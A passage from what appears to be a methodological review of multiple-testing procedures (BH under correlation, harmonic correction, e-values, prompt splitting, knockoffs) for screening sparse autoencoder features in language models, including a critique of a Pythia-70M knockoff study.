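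The truth is probably near the lower end of the range between Lei's 12% and Wei's 63%. Wei proves that if a fixed number of shared factors produces all the correlation, then as q shrinks, the worst case grows exactly as in Lei's examples. Ordinary cases can be far milder. In one of Wei's examples, 199 zero effects have correlations of 0.09 with each other and −0.3 with a single strong effect. The two-sided FDR is 0.6% below q at q = 0.05 and 0.3% above q at q = 0.005.

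Three other results cover narrower cases:

- *Exact Simes inequalities for two-sided Gaussian tests* (2026) considers screens with no true effects. The chance that BH reports anything is then at most q for every correlation matrix, provided q is below a value that depends on the number of features.
- Lyu and Wang (2026), in *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence*, study a fixed number of one-sided tests. As q shrinks, the FDR can stay above qπ₀ by a fixed proportion only if some zero effect has a nearly perfect correlation with another feature. This is some reason to look for near-copies among the features, but the result does not cover numbers of features that grow as q shrinks.
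- Ghosh and Sarkar bound the FDR for a given correlation matrix, using how well the other estimates jointly predict each one. With all correlations equal to 0.3 and q = 0.10, their approach gives a bound of 16% for ten features. For 10,000 features the bound is above 100%, so it is useless there. A researcher with 400 prompts could not estimate the inputs anyway, because 9,999 other features will predict any one feature perfectly on so few prompts.

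### What this means for stated directions

In all these results, an error is a finding whose true effect is zero. With strict statements, each such finding also has the wrong direction, so the directional error rate of directional BH exceeds q in Dobriban's example. The FCR of the ranking procedure with symmetric intervals does too, because that procedure selects the same features and its intervals never contain zero. At q = 0.01, both rates exceed 0.0104.

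Weak statements need a separate calculation, because calling a zero effect "zero or negative" is correct. BH at level 0.01 corresponds to a target of 0.005 for weak statements. In Dobriban's example, the harmful values of Z push the zero effects upwards, so nearly all of the false findings from those values are called positive. In the limit of many features, these findings contribute about 0.0037 to the error rate and the remaining values of Z add about 0.0030, for a total of 0.0067, which is above the target. If Z pushed the zero effects downwards instead, BH would select just as many of them but call most of them "zero or negative", and the rate would be about 0.0049, just below the target. Lei's larger one-sided values apply to researchers who look only for positive effects, with one-sided p-values.

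Wei's upper bound, in contrast, extends to directions and intervals if the errors of all m estimates are jointly normal. Suppose directional BH reports R features. A reported estimate with the wrong sign must have an error at least as large as the cutoff for level Rq/m. A symmetric interval at that level misses the true effect only if the error exceeds the same cutoff. So if a share x of the R reported directions or intervals is wrong, at least xR of the m errors reach the cutoff. By Wei's inequality, this happens with probability at most eq/x. The bounds above therefore hold for the mixed directional FDR and for the FCR, with π₀ replaced by 1. At q = 0.01, the chance that half or more of the reported directions are wrong is at most 5.4%.

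Weinstein and Yekutieli pointed out that nobody had proved even directional BH valid under PRDS, let alone their own intervals.

### A simulation with smooth positive correlation

Weinstein and Yekutieli tested their procedure on simulated brain scans of 16 subjects, with 1,000 points in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid. The noise was smooth, so nearby points had similar errors. They used three degrees of smoothness, set around the estimate from the loss-aversion study. The share of points with a real correlation was 0, 10%, 50% or 90%, and all real correlations in a given setting had the same positive value. They ran 100 rounds per setting at q = 0.1, once with quasi-conventional intervals and once with MQC intervals.

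The estimated FCR was below 0.1 in almost every setting. As with independent data, the MQC intervals came closer to 0.1 than the quasi-conventional ones. This is good evidence that smooth local correlation does not do much harm on average.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about the inside of a language model. Its correlations were positive and faded with distance, while a model's features can have strong negative correlations and may all respond to one property of the prompts. With 100 rounds, the simulation also could not have detected a small excess in the FCR. If no effects are real, the share of wrong intervals in each round is either 0 or 1, so an estimated FCR of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.03. Factor values like those that cause the excess in Dobriban's example would occur in only about six of 100 rounds. The simulation also summarised each setting by an average, which hides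 the variation between studies.

### Simulating one's own screen

A researcher can instead simulate the planned procedure with the correlation measured in the model. This takes little computing time, because it needs no further runs of the model:

1. Take the scaled table X from the earlier calculation, in which every feature has mean 0. Draw one standard normal number gₖ for each prompt k, multiply the row for that prompt by gₖ, add up the rows, and divide by √(n − 1). The result is one normal error for each feature, with exactly the measured correlations.
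2. Choose a true effect for each feature, in standard errors, and add it to the simulated error.
3. Run the whole procedure at the planned q, and record the share of wrong directions and the share of intervals that miss.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. Report the average of each share, and also the value that it exceeds in 5% of the repetitions.

For 10,000 features and 400 prompts, each repetition takes about four million multiplications to produce the errors.

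The choice of effects in step 2 matters most. Sun notes that most simulations assign the real effects to random features, which rules out the kind of alignment that made BH fail in Dobriban's example. Trying several assignments is better. One assignment keeps each effect on the feature where the study found it, after shrinking it towards zero with a method such as ash. Another is deliberately unfavourable. It gives the largest effects to features that respond strongly to the leading shared factor, with signs chosen so that one extreme of the factor pulls them all towards zero. If the error rate stays near q even then, correlation is unlikely to be a serious problem for the average.

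Rare values of the factor can dominate that average, but ordinary random draws will include few of them. Dobriban therefore divided the factor's normal distribution into 1,000 equally probable slices and drew one value from each. The same method works here for the leading factor of the measured table, with the other random numbers drawn as usual.

Chance correlations in the simulation's table of 400 prompts make the simulated studies vary somewhat more than real ones would. The simulated errors are also exactly normal, so they cannot show the problems that skewed effects cause.

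A second check does not assume normality. The researcher subtracts each feature's average effect, then reverses the signs of all the features' effects on the same randomly chosen half of the prompts. This keeps the features' correlations but removes their true effects, so everything the procedure then reports is false. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (2025) recommends synthetic null data of this general kind, after finding that BH can report very many false positives in strongly dependent biological data. If the check is repeated and a few per cent of the sign-reversed data sets produce hundreds of findings, a long list from the real data is also suspect, especially if nearly all of its directions agree. The most direct test is then to measure the listed features again on new prompts, because the shared factor takes a new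 value in each sample.

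## Procedures that stay valid under any correlation

Correlation can raise the error rate of the usual procedures above q, so a researcher who wants a proven guarantee needs a different procedure or new data. The simplest option is to compute a Bonferroni interval for every feature, at level q/m. As Weinstein and Yekutieli note, the chance that any of the m intervals misses is then at most q, so the FCR is too. This holds under any correlation because the probability of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their probabilities. But Bonferroni intervals are inefficient when there are many features.

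### The harmonic correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli proved in 2005 that the FCR adjustment holds under any correlation if the researcher first divides q by

H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The sign-determining procedure then works as before, except that the level at rank r is rq/(mH) instead of rq/m, and the level of the R reported intervals is Rq/(mH).

The divisor is about 6.8 for 512 features, 9.8 for 10,000 and 11.0 for 32,768. Doubling the number of features adds about 0.7 to it. With 32,768 features and q = 0.10, the researcher therefore runs the procedure at about 0.009.

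To see where H comes from, take one feature and let k be the shortest list length at which its interval would miss the true effect. Intervals get narrower as the list grows, so the interval misses only if R is at least k. A miss adds 1/R to the share of errors, which is at most 1/k. If the interval has exactly its nominal coverage, k equals each of the values 1, 2, …, m with probability q/(mH). The expected contribution is therefore at most

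q/(mH) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) = q/m,

and the m features together contribute at most q. The argument does not depend on how the researcher arrived at R, so it covers any selection rule as well as any correlation.

In the ten-feature example, H is 2.93 and the procedure reports three features (4.1, −3.2 and 2.6) with a half-width of 2.567. Bonferroni intervals have a half-width of 2.576 and determine the same three signs, while limiting the chance of any miss to 10%. The harmonic correction gives narrower intervals than Bonferroni only when R is larger than H. In a screen of 10,000 features, this requires reporting at least ten. The researcher has to choose between the two methods before seeing the estimates.

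No smaller divisor works for every form of dependence. *More powerful multiple testing under dependence via randomization* (Xu and Ramdas, 2024) describes an example by Guo and Bhaskara Rao in which BH at level q/H has an FDR of exactly q. In the example, no feature has an effect. For each n, there is a probability of q/(nH) that exactly n randomly chosen features get p-values just small enough for a list of length n, while all the others get p-values too large to pass. BH then wrongly reports those n features. Errors in ablation estimates are unlikely to follow this pattern. For normal errors, the worst two-sided examples that Lei found at q = 0.10 had an FDR of about 12%, so dividing q by ten is probably far stricter than necessary.

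A researcher who can predict the length of the list can get narrower intervals. The harmonic correction protects lists of every length from 1 to m. Xu and Ramdas discuss a more general version that lets the researcher spread the protection over list lengths differently. Suppose a researcher with 10,000 features and q = 0.05 protects only lists of 100 to 1,000 features, in the same proportions as before. The divisor becomes 1/100 + 1/101 + … + 1/1,000 = 2.31, and the level is (R − 99)q/(2.31m). For a list of 500, the half-width falls from 3.66 to 3.33. However, the researcher cannot report any features if fewer than 100 qualify.

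### Intervals built from e-values

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most one when a hypothesis is true. A large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis because, by Markov's inequality, the e-value of a true hypothesis reaches 1/α with probability at most α. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) uses e-values to build confidence intervals. For every possible effect θ, the researcher computes an e-value E(θ) for the hypothesis that θ is the true effect. The interval at level α contains every θ for which E(θ) is below 1/α.

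For a normal estimate Y, one choice of e-value is

E(θ) = ½ exp(λ(Y − θ) − λ²/2) + ½ exp(−λ(Y − θ) − λ²/2),

where λ is a positive number fixed in advance. If θ is the true effect, each exponential has an expected value of one. The interval extends about ln(2/α)/λ + λ/2 to each side of Y. The best λ for a given level is √(2 ln(2/α)), which makes the half-width √(2 ln(2/α)) too. At the 5% level this is 2.72, compared with 1.96 for the ordinary interval.

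In return for the extra width, the researcher can report R features at level Rq/m without dividing by H. The interval for feature i then misses only if Eᵢ(θᵢ) is at least m/(Rq), in which case (Rq/m)Eᵢ(θᵢ) is at least 1. So in every data set,

share of intervals that miss ≤ (1/R) × Σ (Rq/m)Eᵢ(θᵢ) = (q/m) × Σ Eᵢ(θᵢ),

where the sums run over the reported features. The list length R has cancelled. Extending the last sum to all m features can only increase it, and its expected value is then at most (q/m) × m = q. Correlation does not matter because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

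The extended sum is also the same for every list the researcher could have chosen. The researcher may therefore look at all the intervals first and pick the largest set that settles the sign:

1. For each r from 1 to m, count the features whose e-value interval at level rq/m settles the sign.
2. Let R be the largest r for which the count is at least r.
3. Report these features, with their intervals at level Rq/m.

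Exactly R intervals determine the sign at this level. If more did, they would also determine it at the next level up, where the intervals are narrower, and R would have been larger. The FCR and the weak directional FDR are both at most q.

The same bound applies when a paper highlights a few findings from a long list. The paper can report 200 features at level 200q/m and repeat three of them in the abstract at level 3q/m, with wider intervals, and the FCR is at most q for each list. Xu and colleagues also prove that if a researcher chooses q after seeing the data, the share of intervals that miss, divided by the chosen q, has an expected value of at most one.

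For normal estimates with known standard errors, however, e-values save nothing over the harmonic correction. The half-widths for a screen of 10,000 features with q = 0.05 show this:

| Features reported | FCR adjustment, independent estimates | Harmonic correction | E-values with λ = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.89 | 4.41 | 4.49 |
| 200 | 3.29 | 3.89 | 3.90 |
| 2,000 | 2.58 | 3.28 | 3.31 |

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the tightest intervals for normal data are not e-value intervals. The case for e-values is stronger when the output has known bounds, because many standard intervals for bounded data, including those from Hoeffding's inequality, are e-value intervals once the researcher fixes λ. If a researcher measures changes in a probability on 1,000 prompts and reports 200 of 10,000 features, the half-width is 0.123 with a well-chosen λ and 0.141 with the harmonic correction.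 The practical gain can be small. In 263 product experiments at Twitter, Xu and colleagues found that e-value intervals met simplified release criteria in 127 and harmonic-corrected intervals in 122.

Xu and Ramdas narrow the intervals further with a random number U, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and independent of the data. The researcher replaces the level Rq/m with the higher level Rq/(Um). Given the data, the chance that U is small enough for the interval to miss θᵢ is at most (Rq/m)Eᵢ(θᵢ), so the FCR is still at most q. At the 5% level, the average half-width for a single normal estimate falls from 2.72 to about 2.35. A similar change improves the harmonic correction. The proof requires the researcher to choose the features before drawing U, so randomisation does not add features to the list.

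When the researcher only tests features, U can add findings. e-BH, the e-value version of BH, reports the R features with the largest e-values, where R is the largest r for which the r-th largest e-value is at least m/(rq). The randomised version first divides every e-value by U. In the ten-feature example with λ = 3, halving each e-value to allow for both directions, e-BH reports two features. The feature with an estimate of 2.6 has an e-value of 13.6, below the 33.3 needed for a third finding, so the randomised version adds it whenever U is below 0.41. If U is below 0.007, it also reports the feature with an estimate of 0.9. The randomised version still controls the FDR, but few readers would accept a finding that depends on a random draw, and a researcher who redraws U until the list looks good loses the guarantee. *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) offers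 another rule, eBH+, which also controls the FDR under any dependence and uses no random number.

### Ablating until the evidence is strong enough

With e-values, researchers can also check the results after every prompt and stop when they like. Suppose the output is a probability, so each ablation changes it by an amount d between −1 and 1. To test for a positive average effect, the researcher starts with 1 and multiplies it by 1 + 0.9d after each prompt. If the true average is zero or negative, the expected multiplier is at most one, so the product is an e-value whenever the researcher stops. To test for a negative average effect, the researcher computes a second product with multipliers 1 − 0.9d. The two products cannot both exceed one, so they cannot support both directions at once.

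To report 200 of 10,000 features at q = 0.05 with weak statements, each feature's product must be at least 10,000/(200 × 0.05) = 1,000. A feature with an average effect of +0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts typically reaches this threshold after about 170 prompts. The ordinary FCR adjustment would need only 44 prompts, which give a z-score of 3.3. The product requires 126 more, but its guarantee needs no normal approximation, holds under any correlation between features, and allows stopping at any time.

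*Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML 2026 workshop) applies this idea to autoencoder features. Khera compares the model with and without each feature, builds a running e-value from these pairs, and applies e-BH across the features. On a synthetic task with known true effects, the procedure produced no false findings in ten runs at a target false discovery rate of 5%. This is consistent with the guarantee but is weak evidence about the exact error rate. If the procedure reported false findings in 5% of runs, a set of ten runs would still contain none about 60% of the time.

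Khera tested 89 candidate features in GPT-2 small on a standard task in which the model must name the right person at the end of a sentence. The procedure found six features, each needing an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05) = 297. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Knockoffs found none on the same data. Khera tests whether a feature is necessary for the behaviour and controls the FDR, not the directional FDR. The researcher could add directions by running two products per feature, as above.

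*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals for intervention experiments that stay valid while the researcher monitors the results or steers the sampling towards suspected failures. One version uses only the bounds of the output. Another places bets like those above and adapts them to the variance seen so far, which cut the sampling needed to establish a result by a factor of 10 to 30. Each interval is for one quantity, so a screen would still need the level Rq/m.

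Researchers who decide when to stop by looking at all the features need each feature's running e-value to be valid given the earlier results of every feature, not only its own. Ablating all the features on each fresh, independently drawn prompt before moving to the next ensures this. If researchers instead ablate one feature on a prompt and return to that prompt at a later step to ablate another, the first result carries information about the second, and the e-values can lose their validity.

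### Selecting on some prompts and measuring on others

A researcher can avoid most of these corrections by choosing the features on one set of prompts and computing the intervals on another. Call the two sets A and B, and suppose that they are independent. Once A has determined a list of R features, that list is fixed as far as B is concerned. An ordinary interval at level q, computed from B, then misses each listed effect with probability at most q. The expected share of misses, given A, is therefore at most

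(1/R) × (q + q + … + q) = (1/R) × Rq = q.

Averaging over A gives FCR ≤ q. This holds for any correlation between features within A or within B, and the level does not depend on m, the number of features the researcher examined first. If the prompts come from templates, no template should appear in both sets, because a shared template would make the sets dependent.

The proof covers the whole list, including the features whose intervals contain both positive and negative values. Dropping those features is another selection, and the proof doesn't cover the ones that remain. Suppose the list has 200 features, 150 with no effect and 50 with an effect of 3 standard errors in B. About 15 of the features with no effect will have 90% intervals that exclude zero, as will about 46 of the others. If the researcher reports only these 61 directions, about 25% of them are wrong. If none of the 200 features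 has an effect, every reported direction is wrong.

The researcher can publish all 200 intervals and leave some directions open. Alternatively, the researcher can treat the 200 features as a new screen, with m = 200, and run the sign-determining procedure on B with the harmonic correction or e-values. This widens the intervals much less than correcting the original screen does. For 200 features, H is 5.9. If the procedure determines the sign for 150 of them at q = 0.05, the half-width is 2.73, compared with 3.89 for a harmonic-corrected list of 200 from 10,000.

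This advantage mostly disappears if the researcher has to split a fixed set of prompts in half, because standard errors from half the prompts are 1.41 times as large, and 2.73 × 1.41 is 3.86. New prompts are therefore far better than a split, and ablating the 200 features on as many new prompts as were used originally takes only 2% as many ablations as the first run.

Features from an autoencoder also depend on the text used to train it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) therefore divides its 1,200 text sequences: 720 to train the autoencoder, 240 to select features, and 240 to test the effects of altering them. It also compares each selected feature with three control features of similar average activation, to detect damage that altering almost any equally active feature would cause.

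### Conditional intervals and the marginal FCR

Conditional intervals, which allow for the cutoff that an estimate had to pass, have a different guarantee under correlation. *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* proves that they control the *marginal FCR*, the expected number of misses divided by the expected number of reported intervals. If each conditional interval misses with probability at most q given that its feature passed, then

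expected misses = Σ P(feature i passes) × P(its interval misses, given that it passes) ≤ q × Σ P(feature i passes) = q × expected reports.

The marginal rate can be very different from the FCR. If 95 of 100 studies report ten correct intervals each and the other five report 200 wrong ones each, the average share of misses per study, which the FCR measures, is 5%. The marginal rate is the share of all published intervals that are wrong, which here is 1,000 of 1,950, or 51%. Strong correlation can produce this pattern.

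The ordinary FCR adjustment does not control the marginal rate. In simulations with 20 strongly correlated estimates and a cutoff of 1.96, *Direction Preferring Confidence Intervals* found marginal rates up to three times the chosen level, even though the FCR stayed below that level. The excess was largest when few features had effects and those effects were weak. Conditional intervals controlled both rates in the simulations, but the paper does not prove that they control the FCR under every correlation.

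The usual conditional interval for a feature's effect stays valid under any correlation only if the cutoff is fixed in advance. A cutoff set with BH depends on the other features' estimates, and when the estimates are correlated, these carry information about the error in the feature's own estimate.

### Using a known correlation

The harmonic correction protects against the worst possible dependence. Fithian and Lei's *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) instead uses what the researcher knows about the actual dependence. When BH is run at level q on one-sided tests, each feature with no effect contributes exactly q/m to the FDR if the estimates are independent, less if all correlations are non-negative, and up to qH/m in the worst case. The method computes this contribution for each feature and tightens its threshold only if the contribution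 exceeds q/m.

Suppose a screen has only two features, A and B, with estimates of 2.2 and 4.1, a known correlation of 0.5, and q = 0.10. The researcher checks A as follows:

1. Remove from B's estimate the part that A's estimate explains: 4.1 − 0.5 × 2.2 = 3.0. This remainder is independent of A's estimate, so the researcher holds it fixed.
2. Suppose that A has no effect. Its estimate could then have been any standard normal value z, and B's would have been 3.0 + 0.5z.
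3. Run BH for each z. If z is above 1.645 or between −2.71 and −1.645, BH reports both features, and A adds 1/2 to the share of false findings. If z is below −2.71, BH reports only A, which adds 1.
4. Average over z: 0.0250 + 0.0233 + 0.0034 = 0.0517.

This is slightly more than the allowed q/m = 0.05. Running BH at 0.096 instead of 0.10 when testing A brings the contribution down to 0.05. The harmonic correction would have required a level of 0.067. After the researcher checks every feature, the final list may be shorter than the researcher assumed in these calculations. In that case, the method drops some findings at random to keep the guarantee.

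In a screen of 10,000 features, the researcher would have to repeat the calculation for every feature that might pass. The proof also assumes that the correlations are known, and it is unclear how thousands of small estimation errors would affect the guarantee. The method controls the FDR, but it does not produce intervals, and its guarantee does not cover wrong signs among features with nonzero effects.

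### Results for the ten features

The methods give the following intervals for the three strongest estimates, with q = 0.10:

| Method | Signs settled | Estimate 4.1 | Estimate −3.2 | Estimate 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCR adjustment, valid if independent | 4 | (2.05, 6.15) | (−5.25, −1.15) | (0.55, 4.65) |
| Bonferroni | 3 | (1.52, 6.68) | (−5.78, −0.62) | (0.02, 5.18) |
| Harmonic correction | 3 | (1.53, 6.67) | (−5.77, −0.63) | (0.03, 5.17) |
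| E-values, λ = 3 | 2 | (1.06, 7.14) | (−6.24, −0.16) | none |
| Prompts split in half | 2 | (0.91, 7.29) | (−6.39, −0.01) | none |
| New prompts, as many as before | 4 | (2.12, 6.08) | (−5.18, −1.22) | (0.62, 4.58) |
| Conditional, cutoff 1.96 | 2 of 4 reported | (2.22, 5.74) | (−4.83, −0.59) | (−0.18, 4.12) |

The two rows with separate prompts apply if the researcher selects the top four features and then runs the harmonic-corrected procedure on them, and if the average effects are the same on the second set of prompts. The estimates of selected features usually shrink when the researcher measures them again, so four signs is an optimistic result. Comparing conditional calibration with the other procedures requires a correlation matrix. If the estimates were independent, it would yield the same four features as BH at level q.

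For most feature screens, new prompts are the best choice. If the prompts come from a fixed benchmark, the harmonic correction is the simplest option for a long list, and Bonferroni is the simplest for a short one. E-values give wider intervals, but they are worth using when the output is bounded, when the researcher wants to stop early, or when nobody can say in advance how the features will be chosen and the data are too far from normal for ordinary intervals.

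## Knockoffs: testing what a feature adds to the others

Knockoffs require no interventions, unlike the procedures so far, which start from estimates of what happens when a researcher alters a feature. The researcher records every feature's activity on many texts, together with an outcome for each text, such as whether a human reader judged it positive. The aim is to find features whose activity carries information about the outcome that the other features do not.

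### Association given the other features

Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, call a feature *null* if the outcome is independent of its activity once the activity of all the other features is known. This is not the same as having no correlation with the outcome:

- A null feature can correlate with the outcome. If a feature for exclamation marks is active mainly in reviews that also activate a feature for praise, it correlates with positive labels. It is null if it adds nothing once the praise feature is known.
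- A feature without any correlation can be non-null. Suppose two features are on or off independently, each half the time, and the outcome occurs when exactly one of them is on. Neither correlates with the outcome, but together they determine it.
- If two features always have the same activity, both are null, even if either one alone would predict the outcome perfectly.

When a yes-or-no outcome is regressed on all the features at once, the p-values of the coefficients can be badly wrong, so applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to them may be unreliable. Candès and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 500 observations and 200 features. The p-value of a null feature fell below 0.1% in 1.5–2.3% of the data sets, about 15 to 23 times as often as it should.

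### Building the copies

Knockoffs, the synthetic copies that serve as controls, have to meet two conditions:

- Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all features and knockoffs unchanged.
- The researcher creates the knockoffs without looking at the outcome.

For example, suppose features A and B are normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The following copies meet the first condition:

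knockoff of A = −0.25A + 0.75B + noise

knockoff of B = 0.75A − 0.25B + the same noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 0.6. Each knockoff has standard deviation 1. It has a correlation of 0.6 with the other feature and with the other knockoff, and 0.2 with its own original. Swapping A with its knockoff therefore changes none of the correlations, and for normal variables with fixed means and variances the correlations determine the whole joint distribution.

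A shuffled copy of A would not work, because shuffling A's values across texts removes the correlation with B. If B drives the outcome and A is null, A still correlates with the outcome through B, but the shuffled copy does not.

The more redundant the features are, the more closely each knockoff has to resemble its original. If A and B had a correlation of 0.99, their correlations with their own knockoffs could not both be below 0.98, and it would take a great deal of data to tell the features from their knockoffs. Candès and colleagues warn that the *equicorrelated* construction, which gives every feature the same correlation with its knockoff, has very low power when there are many features.

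### The statistic W and the threshold

The researcher fits one model to the features and knockoffs together and measures the importance of each, for instance by the absolute value of its regression coefficient. The statistic for feature j is

Wⱼ = importance of feature j − importance of its knockoff.

Other formulas are possible, as long as swapping a feature with its knockoff reverses the sign of W for that feature and leaves all the other values unchanged. The researcher then finds the smallest t above zero for which

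(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and reports every feature with W ≥ t.

Suppose fourteen features have W values of 3.1, 2.7, 2.2, 1.9, 1.6, −1.4, 1.2, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, and q is 0.2. At t = 0.7, ten features have W ≥ 0.7 and one has W ≤ −0.7, so the ratio is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2. The ratio is higher at every smaller t, so the researcher reports the ten features with W ≥ 0.7.

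The numerator is at least 1, so any list must contain at least 1/q features, which is 20 at the 5% level. If the knockoffs ran at that level, this may partly explain why they found none among Khera's 89 candidate features, where e-values found six. For short lists, Candès and colleagues describe a *conditional randomisation test*. It redraws one feature many times from its distribution given the others, and compares the original feature's importance with that of the redrawn versions. This gives a p-value for each feature, but reporting six of 89 candidates at the 5% level would take at least about 300 redraws per feature.

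### Why null features fall equally on both sides

Suppose feature j is null and its recorded activity is swapped with its knockoff. By the first condition, the joint distribution of features and knockoffs stays the same. The relation to the outcome also stays the same, because given the other features, the outcome depends neither on feature j nor on any knockoff. The swap reverses the sign of Wⱼ, so Wⱼ and −Wⱼ are equally likely. The same argument works for any set of null features at once, so given the sizes of all the W values, the signs of the null ones are independent, fair coin flips.

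The negative side thus shows how many null features to expect on the positive side. By the threshold rule, the share of null features on the list is at most

q × (null features with W ≥ t) / (1 + null features with W ≤ −t).

If t is fixed and N null features have an absolute W of at least t, the expected value of this fraction is 1 − 1/2ᴺ, which is below 1. The researcher chooses t from the data, but Barber and Candès prove that the expected value is still at most 1, so the FDR is at most q.

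This argument does not require the features to be independent. An unusual sample of texts can make thousands of null features look important, as the shared factor did in the earlier simulations, but it makes their knockoffs look equally important. The proof also requires no model of how the outcome depends on the features, but the researcher has to know the features' joint distribution.

### Directions in the linear model

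W measures importance, so it does not give a direction. Barber and Candès obtain one by assuming a linear model,

y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₘXₘ + error,

where y is the outcome, Xⱼ is the activity of feature j, and the errors are independent and normal with the same variance. The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the expected outcome per unit of feature j's activity when the other features stay the same. The number of texts must be at least 2m. In this setting the researcher computes the knockoffs from the recorded activities alone, so that all the sums of products between columns match, and the features can have any distribution.

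To estimate the sign of βⱼ, the researcher multiplies the outcome on each text by the difference between the feature and its knockoff, and adds up the products:

Dⱼ = Σ (Xⱼ − knockoff of Xⱼ) × y.

If every column has length 1, Dⱼ is normal with mean sⱼβⱼ, where sⱼ is 1 minus the dot product of the feature and its knockoff. When the sign of Dⱼ is used as the estimated sign, the threshold rule controls the mixed directional FDR at q without any adjustment and does not require knowing the error variance.

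The proof holds everything fixed except the signs of the Dⱼ. The size of each Wⱼ is then fixed too, and its sign depends only on the sign of Dⱼ. This determines which direction the researcher would state for each feature if Wⱼ were positive. If that direction is wrong, Wⱼ can be positive only if Dⱼ has the wrong sign, which has a probability of at most one half. Like null features, these features are therefore at least as likely to have a negative Wⱼ as a positive one.

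A researcher who wants only features with positive coefficients cannot select features first and then delete the negative ones, because the error-rate guarantee covers only the whole list. *Response-guided knockoffs for prespecified directional FDR control in linear models* confirms in simulations that doing so can push the error rate above the target. It proposes the signed-knockoff filter, which first keeps the features that would be reported as positive if selected, then applies the threshold rule to those alone.

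*Split Knockoffs for Multiple Comparisons* (Cao, Sun and Yao, 2023) extends directional control to claims about differences between coefficients, such as claims that one feature has a larger coefficient than another. The proof also assumes a linear model with normal errors and requires splitting the data.

Outside the linear model, the theorem of Candès and colleagues covers only the error of selecting null features, not wrong signs. A feature's direction may not be clear there either. For example, if the outcome occurs when exactly one of two features is on, each feature makes the outcome more likely when the other is off and less likely when the other is on. Even in the linear model, the method gives no intervals.

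### The Pythia-70M study

The November 2025 study *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applied knockoffs to the small language model Pythia-70M. It recorded the activity of an autoencoder with 32,768 features on 4,096 film-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative. It kept the 512 features with the highest average activity, built equicorrelated knockoffs from a normal distribution, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. W was the difference between the absolute coefficients of a feature and its knockoff. At q = 0.1, the rule gave a threshold of 0.158 and selected 129 features.

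The rule requires (1 + k)/129 ≤ 0.1, where k is the number of features with W at or below −0.158, so k was at most 11. If no two W values had the same absolute value, k was exactly 11, because with ten or fewer the next smaller value of t would also have met the condition and the threshold would have been lower.

If the knockoffs were valid, we would expect about a dozen of the 129 features to be null. The actual number could be higher, so the study goes too far when it suggests reporting that at most 10% of its discoveries are false positives.

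**The knockoffs are not distributed like the features.** An autoencoder feature is exactly zero on most texts where its concept is absent, and one of the top ten features was active on only 5.2% of the inputs. A normally distributed knockoff is almost never zero, can be negative, and is symmetric around its mean, so swapping a feature with its knockoff changes the joint distribution. The study says that its guarantee doesn't assume normality, but its method of constructing the knockoffs does assume it.

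*Robust inference with knockoffs* (Barber, Candès and Samworth, 2018) shows that the FDR rises in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution of each feature given the others. It also points to cases with heavy-tailed features where matching only the means and covariances failed to control the FDR. Here the error is large and could produce false findings. Suppose feature C is active almost only when A and B are both active, and reviews are usually positive when A and B are both active. C is null if it adds nothing to A and B, but a logistic regression without a term for the combination of A and B can use C in its place. A correct knockoff of C would follow the same pattern and be just as useful, but one drawn from a normal distribution copies only the linear correlations, so C will usually be more useful than its knockoff.

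**Some features that were not selected still carry information about sentiment.** A feature can miss the threshold because the test has low power or because another feature carries the same information, so it does not follow that about 75% of the 512 features are uninformative, as the study concludes. Its own figures suggest that more than 25% are informative. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. If null features are equally likely to fall on either side, at most about 360 features are null and at least 150 are informative. About 116 of the informative features would be among the 129 selected. These figures cover only the 512 most active features, not the other 32,256. Choosing features by activity does not use the labels, so the error rate remains valid, but the test then measures what a feature adds to the other 511.

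**The measures of separation are circular.** Selecting the features with the highest W guarantees a gap in W between them and the rest. The study treats two measures of this gap as evidence of real signal: the average W of the selected features was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest, and the standardised difference between the groups (Cohen's d) was 1.79. If all the W values were random draws from a normal distribution, selecting the top quarter would give a ratio of about 2.0 and a Cohen's d of about 2.7.

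The classifier's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak evidence, because the study measured it on the training sentences. The main text describes the classifier as fitted to all 512 features and their knockoffs, or 1,024 columns. A least-squares fit to 1,024 random columns would correctly classify about 72% of 4,096 random labels on its training data. The study's penalty would reduce this figure, but measuring by how much would require new sentences.

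**Negative values do not mark misleading features.** Half of all null features have a negative W by chance, and the threshold rule depends on this. About a dozen null features are expected at or above 0.158, so about a dozen are also expected at or below −0.158, and the study found 11. It describes the five features with the lowest W values (−0.445 to −0.297) as "actively misleading" for the task and suggests that they capture spurious relationships. But it used a single random seed, and another draw of the knockoffs would probably put different features at the bottom.

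W does not indicate direction, so the feature with the highest W, 1.553, could be associated with either positive or negative reviews. The sign of its regression coefficient would be a natural guess at the direction, but the directional theorem does not cover that guess because the outcome is a yes-or-no label.

The study's outcome was sentiment labels from people, not the model's output. The study never altered a feature or measured what Pythia-70M predicted, and a feature can track sentiment without affecting the model's next word. The study acknowledges that association does not imply causal importance, and Barber and Candès likewise exclude causal questions from their framework.

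Of the 140 features with an absolute W of at least 0.158, 129 had a positive W, a split that fair coin flips would almost never produce. The real activations therefore predict the labels better than normally distributed copies with the same means and covariances do. Some of the 512 features very likely carry information of their own about sentiment, but the study does not establish how many of the 129 do.

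### Methods for deep networks

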